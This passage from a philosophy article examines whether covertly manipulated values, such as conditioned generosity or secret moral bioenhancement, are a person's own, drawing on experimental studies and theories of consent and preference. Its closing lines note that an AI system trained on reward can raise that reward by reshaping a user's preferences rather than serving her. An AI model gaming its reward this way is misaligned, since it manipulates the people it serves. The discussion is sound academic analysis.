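But this reply works only if the intervention helps people respond to reasons. A drug that merely made violence feel disgusting would make people squeamish without making them good. Vojin Rakić makes a related objection to compulsory doses of the hormone oxytocin. He argues that oxytocin has moral benefits only alongside moral reflection, which compulsion undermines.

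Crutchfield argues in *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* (2018) that if moral enhancement should be compulsory, it should also be secret. He assumes that the enhancement is necessary to prevent ultimate harm and that it will be safe and effective, though he admits that no existing intervention is. He compares two programmes. In the open one, doctors give children the enhancement as they do vaccines, and it goes on the children's medical records. In the secret one, children receive it at the same time as their vaccinations, but only a few people know and there is no record.

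Crutchfield judges the two programmes by the values that guide public health. An open programme would let some people avoid the treatment, which would make ultimate harm more likely. It would also distress unwilling people, and the state would have to tax, isolate or imprison those who refused. The secret programme would need no such penalties and would treat everyone alike. He concedes that the open programme does better on transparency and perhaps on trust and solidarity, but he considers these less important. Crutchfield does not argue in the article that enhancement ought to be compulsory, and he says that readers who find secrecy unacceptable may take his argument as a reason to reject compulsion. In *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good*, Crutchfield (2021) argues that enhancement should be both compulsory and covert.

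His most surprising claim is that secrecy is better for autonomy. He grants that an enhancement influences people from outside, but points out that so do many other things. In one experiment, people who had found a dime in a phone booth were much more likely to post a letter that someone seemed to have mislaid. As for authenticity, he thinks people will find it hard to embrace values they know somebody gave them, but will have no reason not to embrace them if they don't know.

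But Crutchfield allows here that "the new capacities are in fact not one's own". If so, the secret programme preserves only people's belief in their authenticity, and prevents them from finding out that the belief is false.

In *Covert moral bioenhancement, public health, and autonomy*, Alexander Zambrano imagines an evil genius who secretly gives people immoral desires that they accept as their own. He thinks Crutchfield would have to call these desires authentic. Crutchfield accepts this in his reply, *It is better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement* (2019). Austin-Eames (2023), in *Should Moral Bioenhancement Be Covert?*, finds this conclusion extremely implausible and adds that the same reasoning would make brainwashed people's beliefs authentic.

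Zambrano also argues that an open programme would let people reject their new values. Crutchfield answers that the enhancement would then fail. Austin-Eames doubts that people could reject such values, since someone who learned that a manipulator had made her want to help her family might be no more able to give up the desire than to change her eye colour. He thinks the advantage of an open programme is that people can refuse the treatment beforehand. They might go to prison for refusing, but they could decide for themselves whether that was worth it.

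Austin-Eames also questions Crutchfield's comparison of risks. Suppose the British government had disguised Covid-19 vaccines as flu vaccines to reach the roughly 3% of people who refused them in the summer of 2021. He thinks such a small increase in vaccination would probably not have justified the deception, especially given what might have happened if the public had found out. Nobody knows how much a secret enhancement programme would reduce the risk of ultimate harm compared with an open one, so he is agnostic about which would be better overall.

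What secrecy takes away is the opportunity to examine an enhanced ideal in light of its origin. Crutchfield says that this knowledge would defeat the enhancement. But if the enhancement had helped people to see the reasons for treating others well, those reasons would still be there after they learned about the drug, just as 17 times 24 is still 408 after the girl learns about the hypnotist. If their new values collapsed as soon as they knew, that would suggest that many of them had never seen the reasons. (Some might lose confidence in perfectly good values, as the doctor's wife lost confidence in her own judgment, but telling them the truth carefully seems a better remedy than keeping it from them for life.)

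Crutchfield's programme has one advantage over the charity's, because he imagines giving the enhancement to children, who may not yet have a settled outlook for it to replace. A child who received it at two and spent the next twenty years questioning her values might come to own them as fully as Nadia owns hers. That would weaken the complaint about authenticity, but her parents could still object that officials had altered their daughter's character without telling them.

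### Goodness, ownership and permission

That an ideal is good, that it is now the person's own, and that it was permissible to produce it this way are different claims, though they are easily confused. On the last day of Irene's conditioning, relieving poverty is a good ideal, but it is doubtful whether it is yet hers. Ten years later, after she has tested and revised it, it may be entirely hers. The charity still had no right to condition her, and any gratitude she feels does not count as permission.

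An influence can also be permissible even if its result is not the person's own, as the case of the interrogator and the terrorist suggested. Crutchfield would do better to defend secret enhancement this way. He notes that quarantine can be justified even though it reduces people's autonomy, and the prospect of human extinction might justify a great deal. He would then have to show that the danger was great enough and that an open programme wouldn't work, but he would no longer need to claim that secrecy makes people's values more authentic. The charity can't defend itself this way, because nothing prevented it from showing Irene its figures and introducing her to families who couldn't pay for heating, as it did in the persuasion variant.

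## What experiments show about judgments of the true self

Irene's generous ideal may seem more her own than the cruel one only because people approve of generosity. Philosophers can't easily rule this out by consulting their own reactions, since they approve of it too. Psychologists have studied the question by asking people about someone's "true self", the person she really is deep down. This is probably the closest everyday idea to authenticity, though participants who use it may not be thinking about self-government.

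### Changes for the better and for the worse

In *Value Judgments and the True Self*, Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) asked 130 people about 12 imaginary characters who had changed. Four had changed for the better, four for the worse, and four in morally neutral ways that involved things like computers or pets. For example, some participants read about a bad father who became a good one, while others read about the opposite change. Participants said whether each change came from the character's true self, from a "surface self" learned from society or other people, or from neither. They also rated how true the changed character was being to the deepest part of himself. Participants attributed good changes to the true self more often than bad ones, and they rated characters who had changed for the better as truer to their deepest selves than those who had changed for the worse.

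A second study, with 201 participants, tested whether participants' own politics affected their judgments. Some characters moved towards values that conservatives tend to favour, such as patriotism and monogamy, and others towards values that liberals tend to favour, such as equality between the sexes. Participants gave higher true-self ratings to changes that matched their own politics, but the effect was small.

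In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman repeated both studies with 803 Americans after registering their plan. The table gives effect sizes as partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in answers that a factor explains once other factors are set aside.

| Effect | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Good, bad or neutral change, on the choice between true and surface self | .39 | .20 |
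| Good, bad or neutral change, on the rating | .33 | .22 |
| Match between the judge's politics and the direction of change | .04 | .35 |

On the nine-point rating, good changes averaged 6.81 and bad ones 5.23. But people still attributed an average of 2.14 of the four bad changes to the true self, compared with 2.72 of the good ones and 1.46 of the neutral ones.

The effect of politics was much larger than in the original. Liberals rated changes in a liberal direction 6.11 on average and changes in a conservative direction 4.89, while conservatives rated them 5.57 and 6.63. This may be partly because Lee and Feldman let participants call themselves independent, so fewer people had to pick a side they didn't belong to.

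In another study, Newman, Bloom and Knobe asked people about a man called Mark, whose feelings conflict with his beliefs. In one version, Mark is an evangelical Christian who thinks homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men. About 57% of liberals said that only his feelings expressed his true self, compared with about 26% of conservatives. In the other version, he thinks homosexuality is perfectly acceptable but has negative feelings about same-sex couples. This time, 38% of liberals chose his feelings alone, compared with 68% of conservatives. Both groups seem to have based their judgments of Mark's true self partly on which side of him they agreed with.

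### Does endorsement matter?

These results make it harder to defend Frankfurt's view by appealing to ordinary intuitions. His unwilling addict seems alienated from his craving, and Frankfurt thinks this is because the addict rejects it. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, thinks it is because the craving is for heroin. He imagines Sandra, who feels a strong aversion to heroin but wishes she didn't, because using it would help her fit in with her friends. She rejects her aversion just as the addict rejects his craving, yet people tend to see the aversion as part of her true self.

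Knobe also describes a neutral case in which Sandra keeps staying up at night to read about one subject but thinks on reflection that she should be studying another. He reports that most people identify her true self with the unreflective desire, the opposite of what a theory of endorsement would predict.

Judgments about what someone values follow a similar pattern. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) discusses an earlier experiment about a man named Jim, who sometimes acts on feelings he wishes he didn't have. When Jim believes in racial equality but feels drawn to discrimination, people tend to deny that he values discrimination. When he believes in discrimination but feels drawn to equality, they tend to say that he values equality.

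Frankfurt could reply that he was explaining what it takes for a person to be active in her own life, not how people use the phrase "true self". That reply is reasonable, but it means he can't count the intuition about the unwilling addict as strong support for his theory.

### The four Toms

Faraci and Shoemaker, in *Good Selves, True Selves*, doubt that people simply assume everyone is good deep down. They had previously tested reactions to JoJo, whom Wolf excuses because of his upbringing. Participants rated his blame at about 5 on a seven-point scale, and rated a torturer without that upbringing at about 6. Faraci and Shoemaker then wrote four stories about Tom. In each, he is a proud racist of 25 who sees a black man trip and fall. The table shows Tom's average blame or praise rating, from 1 to 7, in their first study of these stories.

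| Tom's upbringing | What he does | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Taught to respect everyone | Spits on the man | Blame 6.68 |
| Taught racism on an isolated island | Spits on the man | Blame 5.40 |
| Taught to respect everyone | Helps the man up, against his own beliefs | Praise 4.28 |
| Taught racism on an isolated island | Helps the man up, against his own beliefs | Praise 5.40 |

A racist upbringing reduced blame for spitting but did not reduce praise for helping. In a new study with 307 participants, Faraci and Shoemaker again found that upbringing affected blame and praise differently. Participants rated the islander 5.5 for blame and 4.9 for praise, and rated the Tom who had been taught respect 6.6 for blame and 4.3 for praise.

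This time the researchers also asked how far the action expressed Tom's true self. A racist upbringing made spitting seem to express his true self less, but had no such effect on helping. The difference was statistically significant, though less clearly so than the difference in blame and praise (F(1, 303) = 4.4, compared with 25.5). A further analysis indicated that the true-self ratings partly explained the pattern of blame and praise.

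These results fit the idea that people assume others are good deep down, but the next one doesn't. The Tom who had been taught respect and chose racism anyway got the highest true-self ratings of all when he spat on the man, much higher than when he helped. Faraci and Shoemaker suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when something outside the person readily explains bad behaviour. An isolated racist childhood would explain Tom's racism in this way, but if he became a racist despite a decent upbringing, people would have no such explanation.

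However, the stories vary more than the goodness of the action. Tom acts on his beliefs when he spits and against them when he helps, so people may have given helping a lower true-self rating because it was out of character, whatever they assumed about human nature. The comparison between the two upbringings is cleaner because it keeps the action the same.

Both explanations predict that people will be more willing to call the conditioned Irene's ideal her own if it is generous than if it is cruel. Their predictions would differ if the charity had instead used open argument to persuade her to be cruel. People who assume that everyone is good deep down should still hesitate to call the cruelty hers, while people who were only giving her the benefit of the doubt would have less reason to hesitate, because they could no longer attribute the cruelty to conditioning.

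### Judgments about manipulated people

Manipulation clearly affects what people say about responsibility. In *Are the folk historicists about moral responsibility?*, Taylor and Maranges (2020) ran three experiments on reactions to manipulated characters like Mele's Sally, who wakes up with a killer's values. In one, 58% of participants denied that the manipulated Sally was responsible, compared with only 2.9% for a Sally who had not been manipulated. Participants excused her because they thought she had less free will, not because they thought she had become a different person. Murray and Lombrozo also found that people hold victims of manipulation less responsible.

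Chandra Sripada proposed that people excuse manipulated agents because the action seems to clash with the agent's deep self. In his story, Bill kills Mrs White after calm reflection and afterwards wholeheartedly endorses the killing. Half the participants read that Dr Z, an expert in indoctrination, had raised Bill from infancy to want her dead. The other half read that Dr Z had planned to do this but Bill came to hate her by chance. Sripada found that participants' views about Bill's deep self and his ignorance accounted for 82% of the effect of manipulation on judgments of freedom and responsibility.

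In *Outsourcing the deep self*, Björnsson noticed that two of Sripada's three statements about Bill's deep self also mentioned Dr Z's influence, so participants might have agreed with them just because Dr Z caused the killing. Björnsson reran the experiment without these references and analysed answers from 301 people. Agreement that Bill acted freely, was responsible and deserved punishment fell from 6.6 out of 7 without manipulation to 5.1 with it. Agreement that the killing clashed with Bill's deep self rose from 1.9 to 3.3, but even with manipulation, the average participant thought the killing reflected who Bill was.

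Björnsson then compared statistical models of how the answers depended on one another. Models in which judgments about the deep self influenced judgments of responsibility, and not the reverse, fitted much worse than the best alternatives. In the best model, 74% of manipulation's effect on judgments of responsibility did not pass through views about Bill's deep self or his ignorance. People seem to have first decided that factors outside Bill's control explained the killing and that he was less responsible, and then concluded that the killing was less truly his.

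This is weaker evidence than an experiment that changed only people's view of the deep self, because a statistical model can only suggest which judgment came first. Newman and colleagues did try to change beliefs about the true self directly, and they conclude that these beliefs cause differences in judgments of praise, blame and happiness. Judgments of the true self and these other judgments may influence each other. But if Björnsson is right about cases like Bill's, someone who says that Irene's ideal isn't really hers may be reporting a view about how much credit she deserves. His result also suggests that ordinary people care where a motive came from, as they should according to historical accounts.

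### Changes for the better with a bad cause

Manipulation makes Irene generous, not a killer like Bill, so Kevin Tobia's work on Phineas Gage is closer to her case. Gage was a railway foreman whose character reportedly changed after an iron rod passed through his skull in 1848. Tobia compared reactions to stories in which Gage changes for the better or for the worse. According to a Brains Blog symposium on this work, people are more inclined to say that someone is still the same person if he has improved, even when the change is very large.

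One contributor to the symposium suggested that people may see a deterioration as a bigger change than an improvement of the same size because they expect character to improve. Tobia was sympathetic to a related explanation, that people may be responding to whether a change is part of normal development, as improvement usually is. A two-year-old who grows up to speak brilliantly still seems the same person, but a brilliant speaker who gradually returned to two-word sentences might not.

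The improved Gage resembles Irene in the illness variant. But even if he is the same man as before, his kindness may not be his own. Irene, too, is still Irene whatever we think of her ideal. Injury also involves no manipulator, and people may care about that.

None of these experiments directly tests covert manipulation into good values. Taylor and Maranges suspected that if psychologists gave a cruel Sally kind values, people would call her the same person but would not praise her for giving to charity. That would match Mele's verdict on Chuck's good day, but it is only a prediction. To test it, researchers could vary whether Irene becomes generous or cruel, and whether the charity conditions or persuades her. They should ask separately whether the ideal is hers and whether she deserves credit for it.

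### What this means for Irene

The intuition that Irene's generosity is her own is weak evidence that it is. Most people approve of relieving poverty, so they would probably be inclined to call her generosity her own even if the conditioning had made the ideal inauthentic. The contrast with the cruel Irene is no better evidence.

The comparison between the conditioned Irene and the persuaded one is more useful, because both become generous. But readers who approve of generosity might still overlook a difference between conditioning and persuasion. In the Tom stories, upbringing affected the true-self rating of a bad action but not of a good one. Readers who see nothing wrong with Irene's conditioned generosity should therefore ask whether they would accept the same conditioning as readily if it had given her an ideal they disliked.

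The same problem would affect a panel that had to certify which of someone's values were authentic. Suppose a man who was promiscuous for years joins a church and becomes devoted to monogamy, and a court wants to know whether monogamy is really his own ideal. If liberals and conservatives on the panel judged like Lee and Feldman's participants, they would tend to disagree about him even if they accepted the same account of his conversion. Each side might sincerely think it was describing the man, even though its judgment rested partly on its own values.

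A politically mixed panel would help with values that divide its members but not with values they share. Lee and Feldman also found that people gave somewhat higher true-self ratings to changes they thought were in line with social norms, though the correlations were small (.21 for liberal changes and .16 for conservative ones). Even a unanimous panel could therefore be endorsing only what is conventional. Its members would at least have more information than the study's participants, some of whom complained that the stories included too little about why the characters had changed. The panel could examine how the man came to his ideal and whether he can question it, and write down its findings before discussing whether the ideal is good.

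### Might the true self be an evaluative idea?

Someone might reply that these judgments aren't biased. Our values are supposed to affect whether we call someone a good friend, and the ordinary idea of a true self may work the same way. Knobe points out that people treat other things similarly. If a rambling academic paper contains one valuable idea, they tend to see that idea as the paper's real essence. They also tend to think that the good things about the United States are what it is "really all about." Knobe calls this pattern important but mysterious, and he describes it without arguing that people are right to think this way.

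If the reply is correct, people who say that generosity belongs to Irene's true self may be using the phrase "true self" correctly. Their disagreement with someone who admires domination would then be partly moral. Defenders of strong substantive accounts might welcome this, since they already think the content of a value can affect whether it is a person's own.

But an evaluative concept of the true self can't serve every purpose that authenticity usually serves. If a judge has to approve of an ideal before calling it authentic, an appeal to authenticity can't protect someone whose values the judge dislikes. And if "authentic" partly means "good", then giving Irene's preferences extra weight because relieving poverty is good, and more weight because the ideal is authentic, would count that goodness twice.

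## Whether manipulated preferences should count

People who ask whether Irene's generosity is really hers often want to know how seriously to take what she now wants. A short argument seems to give the answer:

1. A preference that someone has because of manipulation is not her own.
2. Only a person's own preferences count.
3. Therefore, a preference that someone has because of manipulation does not count.

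Frankfurt rejects the first premise, and on most of the other accounts its truth depends on details such as whether the person can now shed the preference. Even if it is true of Irene in the first months after the conditioning, the second premise is unclear, because "count" can mean at least three things. A preference may count as a guide to what is good for the person, as consent that gives other people permission to do something, or as a claim that a group has to weigh when it decides together.

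The same preference can count in some of these ways and not in others. A smoker's preference for cigarettes may be a poor guide to what is good for him. But if he refuses treatment for his addiction, his doctor has to accept that, and when his town votes on smoking in parks, his vote counts as much as anyone else's.

### What is good for her

In his 1996 book *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics*, L. W. Sumner argued that welfare consists in authentic happiness, which he understood as informed and autonomous satisfaction with one's life. Without these requirements, a man who is happy only because he doesn't know that his business partner is robbing him would be doing as well as he thinks. So would a woman who is content with very little because everyone around her taught her to expect nothing more.

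Irene's satisfaction seems to fail both requirements, because she knows nothing about the conditioning, and the charity instilled the standard by which she judges her life. But this affects only the satisfaction that depends on her ideal. She also enjoys music and a good night's sleep, and these still do her good even though the charity has tampered with her views about poverty.

Jennifer Hawkins objects in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* that Sumner's autonomy requirement concerns only the social origins of a person's values. Other attitudes with deep psychological roots can distort someone's view of her life just as badly. A man who believes, because of depression, that he deserves no better might be satisfied with a miserable job, though nobody indoctrinated him. The illness variant of Irene's case raises a similar difficulty, because a disease isn't a social influence.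 Badhwar also thinks, in *Happiness*, that Sumner's test is too easy to pass, since it counts some plainly inauthentic people as authentic.

Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, begins by asking what we need the idea of authenticity for. He doubts that anyone could settle what makes a person's life go well without regard to what she wants, but he also doubts that satisfying every preference she happens to have would make it go well. He therefore thinks we need some property that picks out the preferences whose satisfaction is good for her, and he calls that property "authenticity", whatever it turns out to be.

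This makes the argument's second premise true by definition, as long as we are talking about her good. But "her own" must then have the same sense in the first premise. For example, we can't show that Irene's devotion is inauthentic on Mele's account and conclude without further argument that it is bad for her to get what she wants.

Colburn himself proposes that a preference is inauthentic if its true explanation is necessarily hidden from the person who has it. He uses the story of a cinema that flashed advertisements for ice cream on the screen too quickly for anyone to notice. (The man who claimed to have done this later admitted faking the evidence.) Suppose someone in the audience wants ice cream because of the advertisements and then finds out about them. She might stop wanting it. She might go on wanting it for reasons of her own, which would show that the advertisements were not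 the real explanation. Or she might be unable to get rid of the desire and come to see it as an unwanted craving. In each case, she can't both know the explanation and keep the innocent preference it was supposed to explain.

It is harmless if a person merely doesn't know why she has a preference. For example, someone may wake up wanting to climb Ben Nevis because of a photograph she has forgotten. If a friend reminded her of it, she could accept the explanation and still want to go.

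On this view, the test is how Irene would react if she learned about the conditioning. If her devotion would collapse or start to feel like a compulsion, satisfying it does not make her life go better. If she could accept that the conditioning explains her devotion and remain devoted, the devotion is authentic. Colburn allows for something similar in the cinema case, where a few unusual people might not mind that the advertisements caused their preference. But a skilled charity could condition Irene not to mind either. Colburn's account then has the same weakness as Frankfurt's, since it implies that a more thorough manipulator would produce a more authentic preference.

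The cruel Irene's preferences could also pass this test. Colburn accepts that malicious preferences can be authentic and that satisfying them might contribute to someone's well-being. He adds that other people need not let Irene satisfy hers.

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi pays less attention to where preferences come from. He identifies a person's true interests with her informed preferences, those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for a medicine that won't work, but his informed preference is for the one that will. Irene doesn't seem to have made a mistake like Ron's, because learning about the conditioning would tell her nothing new about poverty. Harsanyi also excludes "spurious" preferences, such as a neurotic person's apparent preference for washing his hands all day.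 Irene's unease about luxuries might be spurious if it is more like a compulsion than a judgment, but her considered wish to give money away probably isn't.

On the simplest view, a preference counts however it was formed, just as an itch gives someone a reason to scratch regardless of its cause. Enoch (2020) makes this comparison in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, but allows that a preference's history may matter more if preferences are already responses to reasons. However, a theory that builds reasons into preferences has little advantage over one that directly specifies what is good for people. He thinks the more important loss is to a different part of a good life, which is shaping it by one's own commitments. Doing so makes a life better, other things being equal, but a choice that results from injustice does not add that value.

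The most plausible view seems to be that Irene's devotion may benefit her by giving her friends, satisfying work and a reason to get up in the morning, but that she has still missed the good of having arrived at the ideal herself, at least until she has examined it properly.

### Consent that results from injustice

A month after the conditioning ends, Irene offers to donate a kidney to a stranger. The surgeon needs her consent and knows what the charity did.

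Enoch thinks consent matters because autonomy is valuable. He distinguishes two values that people call autonomy. Someone has sovereignty over a matter if she has the last word about it, and nonalienation if her own deep commitments determine what happens. Irene has sovereignty over her kidney if the surgeon does whatever she decides. It is less clear that her decision has nonalienation.

According to Enoch, a preference lacks this value, at least to some extent, if an injustice to the person shaped it in the appropriate way. It can lack this value even if she endorses it wholeheartedly, since a deeply oppressed person's endorsement may only show how deep the oppression goes. He also denies that the preference's content determines whether it has this value. One of his reasons is a case very like Irene's, in which somebody uses unjust means to change a person's bad preferences into better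 ones. Nothing is wrong with what she now prefers, but her preferences still lack autonomy.

The words "in the appropriate way" are meant to exclude accidents. If a kidnapper locks a woman in a room for years with nothing but a piano, she may come out loving to play. The kidnapping caused that love, but its injustice played no part, so Enoch doesn't think her autonomy suffers in this respect. He admits he has no precise account of the difference.

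He argues that consent gets much of its force from autonomy, so consent that rests on preferences shaped by injustice may not have its full force. Suppose someone lies to a music lover about her prospects as a musician. She comes to prefer a career in philosophy, and she lets a friend take her instruments. The friend may not have the full permission that her words seem to give him, even if he knew nothing about the lie.

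Enoch also criticises John Stuart Mill, who condemned Mormon polygamy but thought the state should not forcibly stop it because the women took part voluntarily. Enoch replies that we need to know what shaped their wills. Some of these women may have chosen the best of several bad options, and taking that option away would make things worse for them. But a woman who consents to marry rather than stay single has not consented to having only those two options.

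Irene's conditioning was an injustice to her and the main cause of her offer. Enoch can't call it unjust merely because it made her new preference non-autonomous, since that would be circular. But the charity also experimented on her for months without asking, which gives him a separate reason to call it unjust. He treats autonomy as a matter of degree, depending on how serious the injustice was and how large a part it played. By both measures, Irene's consent to the operation is weak.

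If a disease had made her generous, there would have been no injustice, so her consent would not be defective in this way. This is awkward for Enoch's view, because a surgeon would presumably be just as worried about a patient whose brain disease made her want to give away a kidney. Enoch can answer that injustice is only one of the things that reduce autonomy.

The surgeon could tell Irene what happened and ask her to come back in a year. Enoch thinks a person can make a preference her own by endorsing it later, perhaps once she understands what was wrong with how she got it, as long as the endorsement doesn't have the same defect. Giving £5 to a street collector doesn't call for this much care, because a mistake would do the donor little harm.

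A doubtful refusal protects Irene in a way that doubtful consent does not, provided that she is competent to decide, as she is in the original case. Suppose she needs an expensive knee operation and refuses it because she thinks the money should go to poor people. Her refusal may owe as much to the conditioning as her offer of a kidney did, but if the surgeon disregards it, he still doesn't have her permission to operate.

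### Interfering for her own good

Paternalism is interfering with someone for her own good without her agreement. Suppose Irene decides to give away all her savings, and her sister asks a court to freeze the account.

We normally have a reason not to interfere with a person's choices because they express her own commitments. Enoch argues that this reason, one of the usual objections to paternalism, shrinks, perhaps to nothing, when injustice has shaped those commitments. He calls this conclusion dangerous and qualifies it heavily. The defect in Irene's autonomy is no reason to interfere, so the sister needs another. Interventions often fail or cost too much, and it is hard to know how much an injustice influenced someone's choice. Freezing the account would also violate Irene's sovereignty, whatever produced her wish to give. Enoch leaves open how much weight sovereignty should have in such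 cases.

The sister also needs a standard for judging what is good for Irene. Irene is ruining herself by her old standards, but by her present ones she is doing the best thing she has ever done. In other cases, a paternalist can appeal to something the person already wants. Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, argues that people's choices can misrepresent their preferences, so we sometimes serve the preferences better by disregarding the choices. An obvious example is a smoker who buys cigarettes every day but has tried four times to stop. Irene's sister can't appeal to a similar wish, because Irene is not trying to stop giving.

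There may still be things Irene has wanted all along. The old Irene would have hated to be penniless at seventy, and the new one has reason to avoid it too, because she would then need money that could have gone to somebody poorer. So without going to court, the sister can ask her to keep enough for a modest pension and appeal to a concern that the charity did not create.

### Filtering preferences in collective decisions

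A group making a decision usually has to consider conflicting preferences, some of which may be vicious. In a 1977 essay, Harsanyi argued that utilitarians should exclude antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy or malice, when they add up what people want. He thought utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards a sadist does not require anyone to help him hurt someone else. The sadist is still a member of the moral community, and his wish for decent housing counts as much as anyone's.

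Goodin calls this kind of exclusion "laundering preferences". Many liberals would deal with vicious preferences by giving people rights, which rule out certain results however many people want them. Goodin calls rights an output filter, whereas an input filter excludes certain preferences before they are counted. He thinks we need input filters because a society disrespects people when it counts others' wish to humiliate them, even if their rights stop the wish from being carried out.

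Goodin argues that respecting what people want can give us reason to exclude some of their preferences. People might each agree to give up their wish to meddle in other people's lives if everyone else did the same. They also have preferences about their preferences, including moral principles and personal ideals. For example, a man who is ashamed of his envy might be glad if his neighbours ignored it.

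These filters need care, because many decent preferences also concern other people's lives. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) considers political, moral and altruistic preferences as well as antisocial ones. A filter that removed every preference about how others live would remove Irene's wish to relieve poverty, even in the persuasion variant.

Harsanyi's filter depends on what a preference is for or what motivates it. It would exclude the cruel Irene's wish to humiliate people even if she had come to it by herself, and would allow the generous Irene's preferences. A filter for manipulation would exclude both women's preferences if conditioning had produced them, but would count the spite of someone who had reasoned their way to it alone. Goodin's appeal to preferences about preferences could justify a filter for manipulation in some cases, because many people don't want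 to act on desires that somebody has secretly given them, but it would not justify excluding the preferences of someone who didn't mind.

### The shelter vote

In a village of 100 residents, 40 favour opening a shelter for homeless people and 60 oppose it. Before the vote, the charity covertly conditions 15 of the opponents, as it did Irene, and they become sincere supporters. Someone discovers this just after the vote. The village could respond in at least three ways.

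| Rule | For | Against | Shelter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count present preferences | 55 | 45 | Opens |
| Exclude the 15 converted residents | 40 | 45 | Does not open |
| Restore their earlier preferences | 40 | 60 | Does not open |

Counting present preferences protects everyone's equal say, and nobody has to investigate anyone else's mind. But the 45 remaining opponents lose because of a trick, and the charity gets what it wanted. Converting 11 people would have been enough to win, 51 to 49.

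Excluding the converted residents stops their new support from helping the charity, but it also denies 15 people a say about a building in their own village, although they did nothing wrong. Nor does the rule fully protect the opponents, because they still lose the 15 votes of those who were converted. If the charity had converted 21 people, the shelter would have won by 40 to 39 even with all of them excluded.

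Restoring earlier preferences removes all of the charity's advantage, however many people it converted. This requires the village to know what the 15 residents used to think and to record votes they would no longer cast. It also ignores the possibility that some of them would have changed their minds anyway, perhaps after talking to someone who slept in the bus station.

Since autonomy comes in degrees, the village might give each converted vote a reduced weight. The shelter would then win if that weight were more than a third, because 15 votes at a third each add 5 to the original 40 and produce a tie. But it is hard to imagine evidence that would show the right weight was 0.4 rather than 0.3.

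If there is time, it seems better to cancel the result, tell everyone what the charity did and vote again. The shelter would pass if at least 11 of the 15 still supported it and nobody else changed sides. The conditioning might still affect the 15, so the second vote would not be perfectly fair, but they would know about it and could discuss it with their neighbours.

People may freeze if the shelter doesn't open before winter. That is a good reason to open it, but not to count the converted votes. If homeless people have a right to shelter, the village should provide it even if the vote goes 60 to 40 against them. Such a right is one of Goodin's output filters, and it can protect homeless people without relying on what the charity did to the voters.

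### Who decides who was manipulated?

The best argument for discounting manipulated preferences is that manipulators should not benefit from them. If present preferences always count in full, anyone who can covertly change enough people's preferences can win any vote. The 45 opponents can object to this even if Frankfurt is right and the converted residents' preferences are entirely their own. Similarly, a football team could complain that somebody had drugged the referee, even if he sincerely believed he had seen a foul.

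The argument against discounting manipulated preferences is that it gives people an easy way to silence each other. Once the village has a rule against manipulated votes, opponents of the shelter have a motive to accuse every recent supporter of having been manipulated, including people who changed their minds after visiting a hostel. Someone has to judge these accusations, and people's values tend to affect their judgments of authenticity.

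Even a fairly accurate panel would wrongly exclude many residents. Suppose it judges each resident separately and is right 80% of the time about both groups. It would correctly exclude 12 of the 15 manipulated residents but wrongly exclude 17 of the other 85, so most of the people who lost their votes would not have been manipulated.

Like some defenders of relational accounts, Enoch denies that it is insulting to say that someone's preference lacks autonomy. He adds that philosophers can ask whether a preference lacks autonomy without telling anyone the answer. This is a fair defence of a philosophical theory. But a panel that strikes out someone's vote has to announce its answer, and the person loses her vote whether or not she feels insulted.

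These problems are a reason to penalize the manipulator. The village can fine the charity, bar it from running the shelter, and hold the vote again without deciding whose preferences are authentic. It still needs evidence that the charity conditioned people, but courts ordinarily deal with that kind of evidence, such as payments, recordings and witnesses.

A person's equal standing is also separate from the weight of any one of her preferences. The converted residents have a vote because they are members of the village, regardless of how they formed their opinions. Suppose one of them, Dennis, lives next to the site and has always worried about noise at night. A planning officer who is collecting people's reasons can give little weight to his new enthusiasm for the shelter and still insist on thicker walls. In an election, officials could discount that enthusiasm only by excluding his vote,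 which would also exclude everything else he cares about. So discounting a preference makes more sense in a survey or a planning inquiry than in an election.

### Earlier and later selves

The third rule for the shelter vote gives priority to what people used to want. In Irene's case, it would give some weight to the wishes she had when she loved comfort.

Harsanyi measures how well off someone is by her present informed preferences, so he would give no weight to her past or future ones. This is often sensible. A vow never to eat mushrooms, made at six, shouldn't decide what someone eats at forty. But if only present preferences count, a manipulator can remove a person's objections by making her no longer want to object.

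We can avoid this without letting the old Irene's tastes govern the rest of her life. The old and present Irene are the same person, so the charity still wronged her even if she no longer minds. Her earlier commitments also still hold. If she promised to pay her nephew's college fees, she still owes him the money, even if she now thinks it would do more good elsewhere.

Her former love of comfort has a weaker claim. If the charity had persuaded her openly, nobody would think she had to keep buying expensive dinners for the sake of her old self. But because she was conditioned, she never had a chance to defend her old plans, so there is a case for protecting them for a while. Her sister could reasonably ask her not to sell the house in the first month. This case weakens the longer she lives with the new ideal and examines it.

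If Irene's sister hired someone to change her back in secret, this would be a second manipulation. It would bypass the same capacities as the first, and on Enoch's account, an injustice would have shaped her restored selfishness too. Mele might be more willing to count the restored preferences as hers, because he makes an exception for people whose earlier attitudes support the implanted value. Even so, other people would have replaced her values twice without asking her.

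Stopping the conditioning halfway through would be different, because it would only prevent further interference. Telling her the truth afterwards would not be manipulation either. If she then wanted to change back, she could consent to a psychologist's help. If she refused, the psychologist might suspect that the conditioning had caused her refusal, but he would still have no permission to treat her.

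The hardest case is one in which Irene gave permission in advance. Suppose the old Irene, worried about cults, had signed a statement asking her sister to have her values restored if anyone ever changed them without her consent. A week after the conditioning, her sister would have a strong case for acting on it, because the new Irene's objection would be what the old Irene had wanted her to overrule. Ten years later, Irene might have cut her donations, quarrelled with the charity and built most of her friendships around work she had chosen for herself. Restoring her old values would then destroy much that she had achieved by her own judgment, and it is hard to see why a statement she signed before any of this happened should settle the matter.

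## Which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve

Irene's sister had to decide whether to follow Irene's past wishes or her current ones. The designers of an AI assistant face the same choice about long-term users, because people's preferences change over the years and the assistant may cause some of the changes.

In AI research, "alignment" means making AI systems act in line with human preferences or values. A common method trains the system to maximize a reward, a number representing how well it has satisfied someone. If the person's preferences can change, the system can increase its reward either by serving her better or by making her easier to satisfy. Training can produce the second result even if nobody intends it, because it reinforces whatever behaviour raises the reward.

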